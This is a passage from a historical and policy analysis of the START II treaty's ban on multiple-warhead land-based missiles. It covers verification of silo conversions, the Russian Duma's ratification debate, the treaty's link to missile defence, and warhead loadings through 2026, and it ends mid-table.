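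A protocol sets out how the missiles are destroyed. The owner first removes the reentry vehicles, drains the fuel and separates the missile into stages. American inspectors confirm the type and number of missiles, then watch as workers cut the stages and nozzles in two and cut up and crush the bus and the platform that held the warheads. The workers then cut up the launch canister, the tube that holds the missile in its silo.

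Russia would still have had 154 SS-18 silos under START I. It had to destroy 64 of them but could convert the other 90 for single-warhead missiles, which spared it the expense of digging new silos. The danger was that it might later convert them back. The negotiators therefore required two physical changes to each silo:

- **Concrete:** workers pour it into the base to a height of five metres, making the shaft shorter.
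- **A steel ring:** workers fit a ring no more than 2.9 metres across near the top, in such a way that nobody can remove it without destroying it and its attachment to the silo.

The SS-18 is about three metres wide, so it could not pass through the ring. The new missile's canister could be no wider than 2.5 metres.

For each silo, the inspecting side could check the concrete either by watching the whole pour or by measuring the shaft's depth before and after it. Inspectors measured from the bottom edge of the closed door down to the floor before the pour, and down to the hardened concrete afterwards. The difference had to be five metres. Watching took longer but gave better protection against a hollow filling. In either case, inspectors could also measure the ring, and these visits did not count against the inspections allowed under START I.

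Afterwards, the United States could make four extra warhead inspections a year at the converted silos. If Russia had secretly put multiple-warhead missiles in 30 of the 90 silos, four random inspections would have had about an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one.

The Senate committee thought it would be very difficult for Russia to return SS-18s to converted silos in secret. Russia would have had to undo or fake the conversion, keep a secret stock of missiles it had supposedly destroyed, and bring them to the silos and fuel them unseen. The committee was more concerned about what Russia might do after inspectors had checked the concrete and the ring, because the treaty then allowed further work on the silo without inspection. Russia had promised to install only missiles of the SS-25 type, but the committee thought Russia could adapt the silo for another missile, perhaps a MIRVed submarine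 missile. The extra warhead inspections were the main protection against that.

### What each side would have given up

The two countries had similar numbers of warheads but divided them very differently between land-based missiles and other launchers. At the end of 1992, the former Soviet Union's land-based missiles carried about 6,600 of its 11,000 strategic warheads. The committee's report breaks down both forces by missile type for December 1994. The totals had changed little by then because missiles taken out of service still counted until they were destroyed. The Soviet column includes missiles in Ukraine and Kazakhstan. The START II columns are estimates by the Congressional Research Service.

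| Warheads on | United States, 1994 | United States, START II | Former Soviet Union, 1994 | Russia, START II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRVed ICBMs | 2,090 | 0 | 5,684 | 0 |
| Single-warhead ICBMs | 409 | 500 | 394 | 805 |
| Submarine missiles | 3,648 | 1,680 | 2,560 | 1,712 |
| Bombers | 4,884 | 1,260 | 1,784 | 744 |
| **Total** | 11,031 | 3,440 | 10,422 | 3,261 |

MIRVed ICBMs carried 55 per cent of the former Soviet warheads and 19 per cent of the American ones. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists 500 warheads on the MX and 1,500 on Minuteman III in September 1990, which was about the same share of the American total.

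Both countries' totals would have fallen by 69 per cent, but ICBMs would have accounted for about three-quarters of the Russian reduction and about a quarter of the American one. The largest American cut would have been in bomber weapons.

The ban would also have made it expensive for Russia to stay near the ceiling. The estimate of 805 warheads on land assumes 105 SS-19s and 700 SS-25-type missiles. Russia had 354 SS-25s in 1994, so it would have had to build about 350 more by 2003, or more than 40 a year, and replace any that wore out. The same 805 warheads would have fit on 81 ten-warhead missiles.

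Even this estimate was optimistic, because 1,200 of the 1,712 Russian submarine warheads were on 120 SS-N-20 missiles. If Russia could not afford to keep those missiles or replace them with other submarine missiles, it would have needed up to 1,200 more single-warhead ICBMs to replace their warheads. Brookings' *Nuclear Arms Control at a Crossroads* (2000) estimated that Russia could deploy at most about 2,000 warheads by 2010 under the ban, well short of the 3,500 allowed. The United States could easily have deployed its full quota.

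### Removing the most dangerous weapons

The American case for the treaty was that a smaller force could still be dangerous if it contained the wrong missiles, as START I had shown. START I cut the number of SS-18s from 308 to 154, but the United States was also reducing its silos, from 1,000 to 550, so the committee calculated that the number of SS-18 warheads per American silo fell only from 3.08 to 2.80. Russia could still have aimed two SS-18 warheads at every silo, with 440 left over.

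Under START II, Russia could not have aimed two warheads at each of the 500 remaining American silos, even with its entire land-based force. That would have taken 1,000 warheads, and Russia would have had 805 on ICBMs. General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the committee that an attack able to disarm the American ICBMs would use up so many Russian warheads that Russia would end up worse off. He also thought that each side would feel less pressure to fire early in a crisis.

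Cost alone would have pushed Russia to keep its multiple-warhead missiles. Linton Brooks, an American START negotiator, told the senators that the cheapest way for Russia to shrink its arsenal was to keep the newest SS-18s and SS-24s and scrap its submarines and single-warhead mobile missiles. Without a limit on warheads per missile, a poorer Russia might have had fewer weapons but a more dangerous mix of them. This is a strong argument for limiting that number directly, since a lower overall ceiling would have made ten-warhead missiles even more attractive to a government short of money.

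The ban would also have made American ICBMs less threatening to Russia, with the MX gone and a single warhead on each Minuteman III.

### The complaint about submarines

Russian critics replied that the treaty abolished their country's main force and let the Americans keep theirs. *The Russian Strategic Forces*, from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, describes the missiles that Russia would lose as the "backbone" of its arsenal and points out that losing them would leave it much less flexibility. Nearly 60 per cent of Russia's missile warheads would have been on land under START I, whereas under START II about 70 per cent would have been at sea, where the American navy was much stronger. Yeltsin had already halved the number of missile submarines on patrol.

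The United States answered that submarines are hard to find and so give nobody a reason to strike first. An analysis of the treaty on the website of the Federation of American Scientists describes the American fleet as a "stabilizing sea-based force". That is right about submarines as targets, but by the 1990s it was only partly right about them as attackers, because the Trident II was widely believed to be able to destroy hardened silos, as the Senate committee itself noted. Russia would have had at most 195 silos, 105 with SS-19s and 90 with the new missiles. Aiming two warheads at each would take 390, and the United States expected to keep 400 W88s, the more powerful of the two Trident warheads.

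The committee assumed that about 10 per cent of missiles in silos would survive a first strike. The attack would then have used 390 warheads to destroy only about 175 Russian ones. It would have been more serious if it also caught the mobile missiles in their garrisons, where the committee again expected about 10 per cent to survive, compared with 80 to 100 per cent once they had dispersed. Of Russia's expected force of roughly 610 mobile missiles, about 60 would have survived in garrison and at least 490 if dispersed. Russia's safety would thus have depended on getting its missiles out of their garrisons in time, and on money for fuel, crews and patrols. By the same method, the committee expected 1,520 American warheads to survive a Russian first strike, 1,092 of them on submarines.

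But the treaty also cut American submarine forces deeply. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On* says both countries accepted steep cuts in their "most treasured" forces. Compared with what START I would have left, START II cut American submarine warheads by 51 per cent and Russian ones by 18 per cent. It cut American weapons of all kinds by about 6,000 and Russian weapons by about 3,500. At the signing news conference, which follows Bush's *Remarks at a State Dinner Hosted by President Boris Yeltsin of Russia* (1993) in the official record, Yeltsin said that the deepest American cuts would be in submarine missiles and bombers. Bush said that he did not see the treaty as one-sided at all.

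The critics had a better argument that the United States could reverse its cuts more easily than Russia could. Russia would have cut its SS-18s into pieces, while the United States would have kept its Trident missiles and only removed warheads, leaving room to put 1,008 back. The United States also planned to assign all 96 of its B-1B bombers, with 2,304 weapons between them, to conventional missions. The treaty let each side reassign up to 100 bombers in this way without physically altering them, and return them to nuclear missions once, on 90 days' notice. The Trident warheads and B-1B weapons together made up more than 3,300 of the roughly 6,000 weapons in the American reduction. Russia had similar rights but could have restored far fewer missiles and bombers.

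American policy gave the complaint more weight. In its 1994 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon stressed the need to be able to double the deployed force quickly if a hostile government came to power in Russia, according to the same Moscow centre's *Nuclear Arms Reduction*. The Carnegie Endowment (2000) reported plans to keep 2,500 warheads as a "hedge" for that purpose and another 2,500 in reserve. In 1998, analysts working for the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, repeated the charge that the Americans had arranged to go on "reducing without destroying".

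### How much the ban cost Russia

The ban applied equally to both countries, but Moscow was bound to lose more than Washington because the former Soviet Union had 73 per cent of the warheads on MIRVed ICBMs. Russia was going to lose many of those missiles anyway, though. About 2,280 of the warheads were in Ukraine and Kazakhstan, which had promised to give up nuclear weapons. Ukrainian factories had also built the SS-18 and the SS-24. Most of the Soviet missiles dated from the 1980s and were nearing the end of their service lives, according to *Russian Nuclear Forces in Ten Years with and without START II* (1999). Yeltsin argued that making the reductions would cost much less than keeping the old weapons safe.

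Losing a cheap replacement was the larger disadvantage for Russia. Under the ban, it could not extend the lives of its newest MIRVed missiles or develop another one, so it had to choose between building hundreds of single-warhead missiles and accepting a much smaller arsenal than the American one.

A lower ceiling would have eased that choice. The submarine missiles, SS-19s and existing SS-25s that the Congressional Research Service expected Russia to have add up to about 2,170 warheads, not counting bombers or new missiles. That is within the 2,000 to 2,500 that Yeltsin proposed in January 1992, but American commanders wanted a higher ceiling. Shalikashvili said that 3,500 warheads were enough to threaten the targets that mattered, and his predecessor, Colin Powell, warned in July 1992 that going far below START II would make it hard to keep effective forces on land, at sea and in the air.

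## Why START II never entered into force

A treaty like START II becomes binding in three steps. First, the governments sign a text. Each then ratifies it, which in the United States requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, and in Russia requires a law passed by both houses of parliament and signed by the president. The treaty enters into force only when the two governments exchange documents confirming ratification. Until then, international law requires only that a signatory do nothing to undermine the treaty's purpose (Boese 2002, *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*).

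The United States and Russia never exchanged instruments of ratification for START II. Both legislatures approved the treaty by comfortable margins, but they voted four years apart and on different texts.

### Two votes on two texts

The Senate approved START II on 26 January 1996. The vote was 87 to 4 according to the roll call in the Congressional Record (1996), not 84 to 7 as in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, was one of the four opponents.

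Yeltsin had sent the treaty to the Duma in 1995. Elections that December gave his opponents a majority, with the Communists as the largest party. The Duma held hearings on the treaty but did not vote. At Helsinki in March 1997, Yeltsin and Bill Clinton agreed to amend the treaty to win over the deputies, and their foreign ministers signed a protocol on 26 September. The protocol, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents*, moved the end of Phase I to 31 December 2004 and the deadline for eliminating MIRVed ICBMs from the start of 2003 to the end of 2007. In separate letters, each side promised to deactivate the missiles due for elimination by the end of 2003, by removing their warheads or by another agreed method. The United States also gained six more years to remove the extra warheads from its Minuteman IIIs.

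The protocol made the treaty easier for Russia to accept, but it also required a second Senate vote, because the Senate had consented to the original dates.

On the same day, the two countries joined Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine in signing several agreements on the ABM Treaty of 1972. One made the four former Soviet republics parties to that treaty in place of the Soviet Union. Others separated defences against long-range missiles, which the treaty limited, from defences against shorter-range ones, which it did not. Like SALT II's warhead limit, the dividing line depended on flight tests. An interceptor slower than 3 kilometres per second was exempt if nobody tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. The same limits on test targets applied to faster interceptors, and the agreements banned interceptors in space.

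Many Republicans wanted fewer limits on missile defence, rather than clearer ones. Helms held that the ABM Treaty had lapsed unless the Senate approved Russia and the other republics as successors to the Soviet Union (Bleek, 2000, *Russia Ratifies START II, Extension Protocol; ABM-Related Agreements Also Approved*). A vote on the 1997 agreements would therefore have given him a chance to defeat the ABM Treaty, and Clinton never submitted them to the Senate.

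The Duma approved START II and the protocol on 14 April 2000 by 288 votes to 131, with 226 needed. The upper house approved them five days later, and Vladimir Putin, the new president, signed the law on 4 May. Article 9 of the law, translated in the Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification*, barred Russia from exchanging ratification documents until the United States had ratified both the protocol and the ABM agreements. START II therefore depended on a Senate vote on missile defence that Clinton expected to lose.

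His successor, George W. Bush, announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day, the Russian Foreign Ministry said that the conditions for START II's entry into force no longer existed and that Russia no longer considered itself bound to respect the treaty's purpose. The ministry blamed the United States for refusing to ratify START II and the 1997 agreements (Acronym Institute, *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14*, 2002). This was only partly fair, because the Senate had approved START II in 1996 and never voted on the 1997 agreements.

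By then the announcement had little practical effect. On 24 May, Bush and Putin had signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012 and did not restrict how many went on each missile. Boese reports that the State Department's spokesman described Bush as "not terribly concerned" about how Russia deployed its warheads. Ten years earlier, Bush's father had made eliminating MIRVed ICBMs the central aim of START II.

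### What the deputies objected to

The most common objection was cost. Lev Rokhlin, a retired general who chaired the Duma's defence committee, said in 1996 that Russia would have to build 500 to 700 extra single-warhead missiles to reach the level the treaty allowed. He put the price at $40 to $50 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* (2000).

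Arbatov (2000), a liberal deputy on the same committee who supported the treaty, gave lower figures in a Washington talk a few weeks after the vote. His figures cover all of Russia's strategic nuclear forces and their command systems over ten years.

| Size of Russian force | Warheads | Ten-year cost | Share of defence budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 6,000–7,000 | $33 billion | 65% |
| START II | about 3,000 | $26 billion | 50% |
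| Planned START III | about 2,000 | $14 billion | 27% |

Rokhlin's estimate for new missiles and silos alone was far above Arbatov's for the whole START II force. The collapse of the rouble in 1998, which made Russian labour much cheaper in dollars, may explain part of the difference. But even by Arbatov's estimate, the force would have taken half the defence budget while the rest of the armed forces were short of money.

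Supporters replied that rejecting the treaty would be worse. Russia's old missiles were wearing out, and Arbatov said that without START II its arsenal would fall to about 1,000 warheads within ten years, while the United States could keep five or six times as many. Putin told the deputies that if this happened, the American force able to retaliate after an attack would be 15 times as large as Russia's, compared with three times as large under START II and roughly equal under START III. Officials added that with the deadline moved to 2007, Russia would lose little from the ban, because most of the missiles it covered would have reached the end of their service lives anyway.

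Deputies also complained that the United States could put warheads back on its missiles faster than Russia could. Two critics, Alexei Podberezkin and Anton Surikov, counted 2,000 warheads that the Americans could keep in storage ready for their Minuteman and Trident missiles. Rokhlin claimed that the treaty let only the United States reuse the warheads it removed. Both countries had that right, and the Jamestown Foundation's *DUMA LEADER REPEATS HIS OBJECTIONS TO START II* calls his claim an error. The Duma took up the complaint in Article 4 of its law, which called for a further treaty to rule out a rapid increase in warheads.

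By 1996, NATO's plans to admit countries in central and eastern Europe had become another objection to the treaty. Rokhlin argued that short-range nuclear weapons based there could hit targets that previously only long-range missiles could reach. In December 1996, NATO said it had "no intention, no plan and no reason" to station nuclear weapons on the territory of new members. The Duma still listed such a deployment among the events that would entitle Russia to withdraw from START II.

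American air strikes twice delayed ratification when a vote seemed near, although the 2000 ratification law doesn't mention either war. In December 1998, after the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, the Duma condemned the attack by 394 votes to 1 and postponed its debate on START II. It cancelled another debate, scheduled for 2 April 1999, after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo in late March.

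The objection most closely connected with MIRVs concerned missile defence. START II would have stopped Russia from using extra warheads on its land-based missiles to overwhelm interceptors. Yuri Maslyukov, a senior Communist, warned in 1998 that Russia might have as few as 300 warheads by 2010 and that even a limited American defence could then stop it from retaliating. If a tenth of those warheads survived an American first strike, a nationwide defence with 100 interceptors, the number the ABM Treaty allowed at a single site, could have fired three at each of the remaining 30. Maslyukov's forecast was much gloomier than most, but the argument also applies, less strongly, to a larger force.

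### How START III was supposed to reduce the cost

According to the Arms Control Association's *Joint Statements of the Helsinki Summit*, Clinton and Yeltsin answered the complaint about cost by proposing a third treaty, START III. It would lower the ceiling to between 2,000 and 2,500 warheads by the end of 2007. It would also provide for destroying warheads, which no earlier treaty had required, and so answer the complaint about American warheads in storage.

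A lower ceiling was worth more to Russia than to the United States because of the ban on MIRVed ICBMs. Under the ban, each warhead that Russia added on land needed its own missile, so cutting the ceiling from START II's 3,500 warheads to START III's 2,500 could spare it as many as 1,000 new missiles. American estimates put Russia's START II force at about 2,900 warheads, including bombers but leaving out missiles not yet built. That was about 600 below the START II ceiling but about 400 above the START III one. If Russia also lost the 1,200 warheads on its ageing SS-N-20 submarine missiles, it would have about 1,700 left. It would then need around 800 new missiles to reach 2,500 warheads, but around 1,800 to reach 3,500. Lower ceilings also saved money by Arbatov's figures, with $7 billion saved in going from START I to START II and another $12 billion in going on to START III.

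Clinton would not open formal negotiations on START III until START II was in force, so Russia had to accept the ban before it knew whether it would get the lower ceiling. Vladimir Lukin, who chaired the Duma's international affairs committee, said in 1997 that the United States could "procrastinate or freeze negotiations" once Russia had ratified, according to the Arms Control Association. He had reason to worry, because Russia would have had much less to offer in exchange for deeper American cuts once it had agreed to give up its MIRVed ICBMs.

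The Duma tried to protect Russia by setting a deadline in Article 4. If the two countries had not concluded a new treaty by the end of 2003, the Russian president would consult parliament and decide what to do about START II. Russia would still have had its MIRVed ICBMs then, though it would have taken many out of service. Mendelsohn and Cerniello point out in *The Arms Control Agenda At the Helsinki Summit* that the extension to 2007 left Russia with the missiles as a hedge, since it could put the warheads back.

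In 2000 the two governments exchanged draft texts of START III. Putin now wanted a ceiling of 1,500 warheads, partly because even 2,000 would have consumed more than a quarter of Russia's defence budget. American officials held to the Helsinki range, although some suggested they might go lower if Russia agreed to changes in the ABM Treaty. START III, which was meant to ease the cost of START II, thus became tied to missile defence as well.

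### Testing three explanations

The unequal burden on Russia helps explain why the Duma delayed START II, but it does not seem to have been decisive. In October 1995 an internal Duma report recommended changing the treaty so that Russia could keep its multiple-warhead ICBMs, and the Helsinki concessions dealt mainly with money and time. But in 2000 the Duma accepted the ban on these missiles without amendment, although it still fell more heavily on Russia. The Duma may have hoped to loosen the ban later, since Article 4 called for a START III that would let Russia take "multifarious approaches" to the structure of its forces. The burden also cannot explain why the treaty remained blocked after the vote, when the next decision was up to the Senate.

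The link to missile defence explains that last stage much better. Article 9 named the agreements the United States had to ratify, and Article 2 let Russia leave START II if the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. Arbatov reports that 92 per cent of the Duma approved the agreement separating the two kinds of missile defence, while only 64 per cent approved START II. An American official told Boese that START II could not enter into force because of the Russian conditions.

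But missile defence doesn't explain the years before 1999 well, because Washington only announced that year that it would seek changes to the ABM Treaty. An internal Duma report had recommended an agreement on regional defences first as early as 1995, but cost and the balance of forces took up more of the debate. Concern about missile defence also helped the treaty in the Duma. Arbatov calls the hope of protecting the ABM Treaty the second motive for voting yes, after fear of American superiority. When the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, Moscow's response was mild. The defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, said that the American system existed only "in virtual space" and that Russia had no need to retaliate, according to Bellona (2002). Russia also benefited from START II's collapse, because it could extend the lives of its SS-18s instead of paying for hundreds of new missiles.

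The postponements of ratification are consistent with worsening relations between Russia and the United States. In December 1998 the Carnegie Endowment published an assessment by Alexander Pikayev, a former adviser to the Duma's defence committee, who judged that Yeltsin finally had a real chance of getting the treaty ratified. The bombing of Iraq began within weeks. Domestic disputes also contributed to the delay. In the spring of 1998 Yeltsin had forced the Duma to accept his choice of prime minister, and deputies retaliated by neglecting his other priorities. That June, fewer than 50 of the 450 deputies attended a briefing on the treaty by the defence and foreign ministers.

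The dates of the two most important events are harder to reconcile with this explanation. The Duma approved START II a year after the war over Kosovo, when Russian opinion of the United States was still poor. Russia abandoned it in 2002, when relations were improving and the two presidents had just signed another treaty. Russian politics had changed by 2000. The Communists had lost seats in the elections of December 1999, and Putin controlled the parties in the middle. Arbatov counted 123 deputies who would have voted for the treaty in any case, 121 who would have voted against it, and 155 in parties that followed the Kremlin. He thought that 70 per cent of the last group would have voted no if left to themselves, which would have given the treaty about 170 votes from these parties, well short of the 226 it needed.

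Each explanation accounts for a different part of the failure. Russia's heavier burden made the original text hard to get through the Duma, and the protocol meant to lighten that burden needed a second Senate vote. Disputes over Iraq and Kosovo then caused further delay. When the Duma did vote, it tied the treaty to agreements that the Senate's Republican leaders opposed. The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty ended any remaining chance that START II would enter into force.

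Earlier Russian approval might have made a difference. If the Duma had accepted the 1993 text soon after the Senate did, START II could have entered into force in 1996 without the protocol. Russia might still have withdrawn in 2002, as Putin had threatened, but by then the original deadline for eliminating its MIRVed ICBMs would have been less than seven months away, and inspectors should already have watched workers cut up many of the SS-18s.

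### Whether the ban or the bargain was at fault

Most of the evidence suggests that START II never entered into force because of the wider bargain rather than the ban on MIRVed ICBMs itself. The Duma's main complaints were about the cost to Russia, the cuts that the United States could reverse and the future of missile defence. Neither legislature rejected the treaty on the ground that the two countries could not define a MIRVed ICBM or check that the other side had given them up. Some members of the Duma's defence committee did object to calling land-based MIRVs destabilising, but because the treaty left similar missiles on American submarines alone. A lower initial ceiling, close to what Yeltsin had proposed in 1992, would have removed much of the cost to Russia without weakening the ban.

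But two of the difficulties would probably arise with any ban on a useful property of a weapon. A ceiling on warheads lets each country choose which weapons to cut, while a ban on one kind of missile does not, and the country that depends most on that kind will want compensation. START II offered Russia some compensation through the SS-19 exception and the reused silos, but it left the most valuable part to a later treaty that the United States had not yet agreed to negotiate.

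The other difficulty is that MIRVs had a legitimate use. They helped a country that had been attacked get its remaining warheads through a missile defence. When Bush and Yeltsin signed START II, the ABM Treaty set the low limits on defences that Spiers had thought a MIRV ban needed, but START II had no provision to keep those limits in place.

The Moscow Treaty shows how easily governments could drop the ban once it became inconvenient. Russia wanted to keep its older missiles, the Bush administration wanted freedom to build missile defences, and a ceiling on warheads allowed both. The SALT II freeze had let each side keep the missiles it already had, which avoided the question of compensation but left all 308 SS-18s in their silos.

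## Warheads per missile since 2002

The collapse of START II left both countries free to keep land-based missiles with several warheads. The United States gave up its own over the next 12 years. Russia kept the SS-18 and built a new missile that carries up to three warheads. The table compares the two forces in 2026. The American figures come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Visually Comparing Sentinel and Minuteman III ICBM* (2026) and the Russian ones from *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026).

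| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs deployed | 400 | about 324 |
| Warheads on them | 400 | about 892 |
| Warheads they could carry | about 800 | about 1,092 |
| Average per missile | 1 | 2.8 |

### How the United States came down to one warhead

The air force retired the ten-warhead MX, renamed Peacekeeper, between 2002 and 2005. *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, an article on the defence news site TWZ, attributes the retirement to arms control agreements, but no agreement in force required it. START II would have banned the missile but never took effect. All 50 missiles fit within START I's limits. The Moscow Treaty, printed in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (2002), limited only each side's total number of strategic warheads and let each government decide the make-up of its forces.

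George W. Bush's administration no longer sized the American arsenal as if Russia were an immediate enemy. It had listed the MX missile among the first cuts in its plan to reduce the arsenal to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads. Keeping the 500 warheads on MX missiles would have used almost a quarter of even the higher figure.

Minuteman III had also lost most of its extra warheads by the end of the decade. A table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2010) lists about 500 warheads on 450 of these missiles, so at most about 50 missiles still carried more than one. That spring, Barack Obama's administration decided to reduce the rest to one warhead each. Its Nuclear Posture Review, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gave the reason as "reducing the incentives for either side to strike first". The Scowcroft commission had made the same argument about the value of missiles as targets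 in 1983.

On 16 June 2014 a crew at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana converted the last missile. The air force's announcement, Pampe's *Malmstrom completes final Minuteman III configuration*, attributes the conversion to the 2010 review and to progress towards the limits of New START, the treaty Obama signed with Russia, also in 2010. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The End of MIRVs for U.S. ICBMs* mentions both reasons but presents the conversion first as a promise kept.

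The numbers support that reading for the last step. Going from 500 warheads to 450 removed about 50, or 3 per cent of the 1,550 that New START allowed, and the navy could have made the same cut by taking a warhead off some of its submarine missiles. The falling ceiling on total warheads probably better explains the larger reduction before 2010, which left little to remove by the time the stability argument became the official reason.

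The policy never applied to submarines. Trident missiles carry four or five warheads on average and can carry eight, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* (2026). The air force also kept its ability to attack silos from land. It moved about 200 of the MX's W87 warheads to Minuteman III to keep their accuracy and power against hardened targets. American silos became much less attractive targets, but each missile in them still threatened a Russian silo.

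### What New START counted

In March 2026, a month after New START expired, the air force tested a Minuteman III with two RVs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two Reentry Vehicles* (2026) reported that the treaty had limited ICBMs to one warhead each. This is wrong. The full text, in the University of Tokyo's World and Japan database, sets three central limits for each side:

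- **700** deployed ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers
- **1,550** warheads on them
- **800** launchers and bombers, deployed or not

Article III of New START counts as warheads "the number of reentry vehicles emplaced" on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed bomber. A missile with ten reentry vehicles therefore used ten of the 1,550 warheads allowed. The articles set no maximum per missile, and Article II lets each side "determine for itself the composition and structure of its strategic offensive arms". Article III's list of existing missile types even includes the Peacekeeper and the SS-18, listed under its Russian designation, RS-20.

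Both countries' conduct confirms this reading. In its last data release, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers, an average of nearly three each and one warhead below the treaty's limit. Russian officials also agreed that their new ten-warhead missile would count under the treaty, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) notes. The United States tested Minuteman III with three reentry vehicles in 2023 and again in 2024, while the treaty was in force, and START II would have prohibited both tests.

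The State Department's fact sheet *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* states that the United States could choose its own force structure. The air force finished converting its missiles while the country was reducing its total to meet the treaty, so the conversion is easily mistaken for a treaty requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service, New START dropped START I's separate limits on missiles thought to be destabilising because Cold War models of crisis stability caused less concern by then and the United States wanted flexibility for its own forces.

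New START still affected how many warheads went on each missile. START I had assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, but New START counted the warheads actually on the missile, so each one left off a Minuteman made room for one on a submarine. By the Arms Control Association's figures, the United States had 220 Trident missiles and 43 bombers deployed when it last released data. With 400 warheads on ICBMs and one counted for each bomber, the treaty's limit of 1,550 left 1,107 for the Tridents, or about five each. With 800 warheads on ICBMs, the Tridents could have carried only about three each. So a government that trusted its submarines more than its silos had reason to keep one warhead on each ICBM, even if it didn't care about the stability argument.

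The ceiling of 700, by contrast, encouraged countries to put several warheads on a missile. A country with one warhead on every missile could have deployed only 700 of its 1,550 warheads, so using the full allowance required several warheads on at least some missiles. The United States put its multiple-warhead missiles at sea, and Russia put its own both at sea and on land.

### What Russia kept and built

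About 40 SS-18s remained in Russia's force in March 2026, more than 18 years after the amended START II would have eliminated them. They make up an eighth of Russia's ICBMs but could carry more than a third of the warheads that the whole ICBM force could carry. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia removed some warheads from the SS-18s to stay under New START's limit on total warheads. Russia's ICBMs could carry 1,092 warheads but are estimated to carry 892. If the whole difference is due to warheads removed from SS-18s, each SS-18 carries about five.

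The newer missile is the RS-24 Yars, a modified version of the single-warhead Topol-M that can carry up to three warheads. Russia had about 207 Yars missiles in silos and on mobile launchers. It first flew the missile in May 2007 and began to deploy it in 2010, after START I expired on 5 December 2009. New START, which Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed on 8 April 2010, listed the RS-24 as an existing type.

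The dates suggest that Russia may have waited for START I to end, possibly to avoid a dispute with the United States over whether a modified Topol-M was a new type. The treaty prohibited testing or deploying an existing type with more warheads than its assigned number, which was one for the Topol-M. A new type could carry several, and Russia was far enough below the treaty's ceilings to add the warheads. This restriction on existing types ended when START I expired in December 2009.

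However, three years from first flight to deployment is not long for a missile. Minuteman III took about two, with far more funding, so START I can hardly have delayed the RS-24 by much, and it did not stop Russia from developing and flying the missile. START II would have banned both flight-testing and deploying it with several warheads, and the first flight came almost five years after Russia declared itself no longer bound by that treaty. The failure of START II therefore mattered more to the RS-24 than the expiry of START I.

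Russia kept deploying the Topol-M until 2012, when it had 78, and is now replacing them with the RS-24. In December 2025 the commander of its missile forces announced that the first regiment at Tatishchevo, which has most of the Topol-Ms, had gone on duty with the new missile. Satellite images from the following February showed that work had only begun on five of the silos. Kristensen and colleagues write that the replacement could add several hundred warheads, but putting three warheads instead of one on each of 78 missiles would add only 156.

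The SS-18's successor, the RS-28 Sarmat, was due in 2018. It flew successfully in April 2022, but a failed test in September 2024 badly damaged its silo, and Russia did not announce another success until 12 May 2026. As of March, Kristensen and colleagues believed no Sarmat was on duty. They expect it to carry up to ten warheads, about as many as the SS-18, and to go into as many as 46 silos. With ten warheads each, 46 missiles would carry 460 warheads, all on the kind of missile that START II treated most strictly.

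### China, India and Pakistan

The American and Russian treaties never applied to other countries, and MIRVs have spread in Asia. China has had some ICBMs with several warheads since at least 2015. India first tested its Agni-V missile with MIRVs in March 2024. In 2017 and 2023, Pakistan tested the Ababeel, a shorter-range missile that it also describes as MIRVed. Pakistan says it needs the missile to get through Indian defences, a justification much like the one American officials gave for MIRVs in the 1960s. In early 2026 China was enlarging its arsenal and rejecting numerical limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

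### After New START expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had proposed in September 2025 that both sides keep to its central limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Donald Trump called this a good idea, but his government sent no formal answer before the treaty expired. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, later rejected the offer and called New START a "bad deal". Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did.

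American commanders said they could put warheads back on Minuteman III but did not commit to doing so. Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the missile force, told TWZ that month that it had the training and capability to reload the missiles if the president ordered it. Admiral Rich Correll, the head of Strategic Command, called reloading a "national-level decision" and said the threats facing the country had not changed with the treaty's expiry, according to TWZ's *Number Of Nuclear Warheads New Sentinel ICBMs Will Carry*. His predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, had gone further in 2024, telling senators that reloading deserved serious consideration.

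The test of 3 March 2026 is weak evidence of a new intention. The air force said it had scheduled the flight years earlier, and it had flown more RVs in 2023 and 2024. Such tests do maintain confidence in a way of loading the missile that the air force no longer uses in its silos. The command's announcement of a further test on 17 November, printed in *ICBM test launch verifies system reliability* (Minot Daily News, 2026), does not give the number of RVs.

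Only about half of the Minuteman IIIs could take more warheads. Those fitted for the W78 can carry three, while those fitted for the W87, which has a larger reentry vehicle, can carry one. With about 200 of each, the maximum is 200 × 3 + 200 × 1 = 800 warheads. TWZ adds that at least some missiles would need a different bus and that it is unclear how many suitable warheads are available.

The next table shows how many warheads each side could add to its missiles, combining estimates from *The Aftermath* and from Kristensen and colleagues. The figure for warheads now on American submarines assumes four or five on each of 220 missiles.

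| | Warheads deployed | Could add | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American ICBMs | 400 | up to 400 | no estimate |
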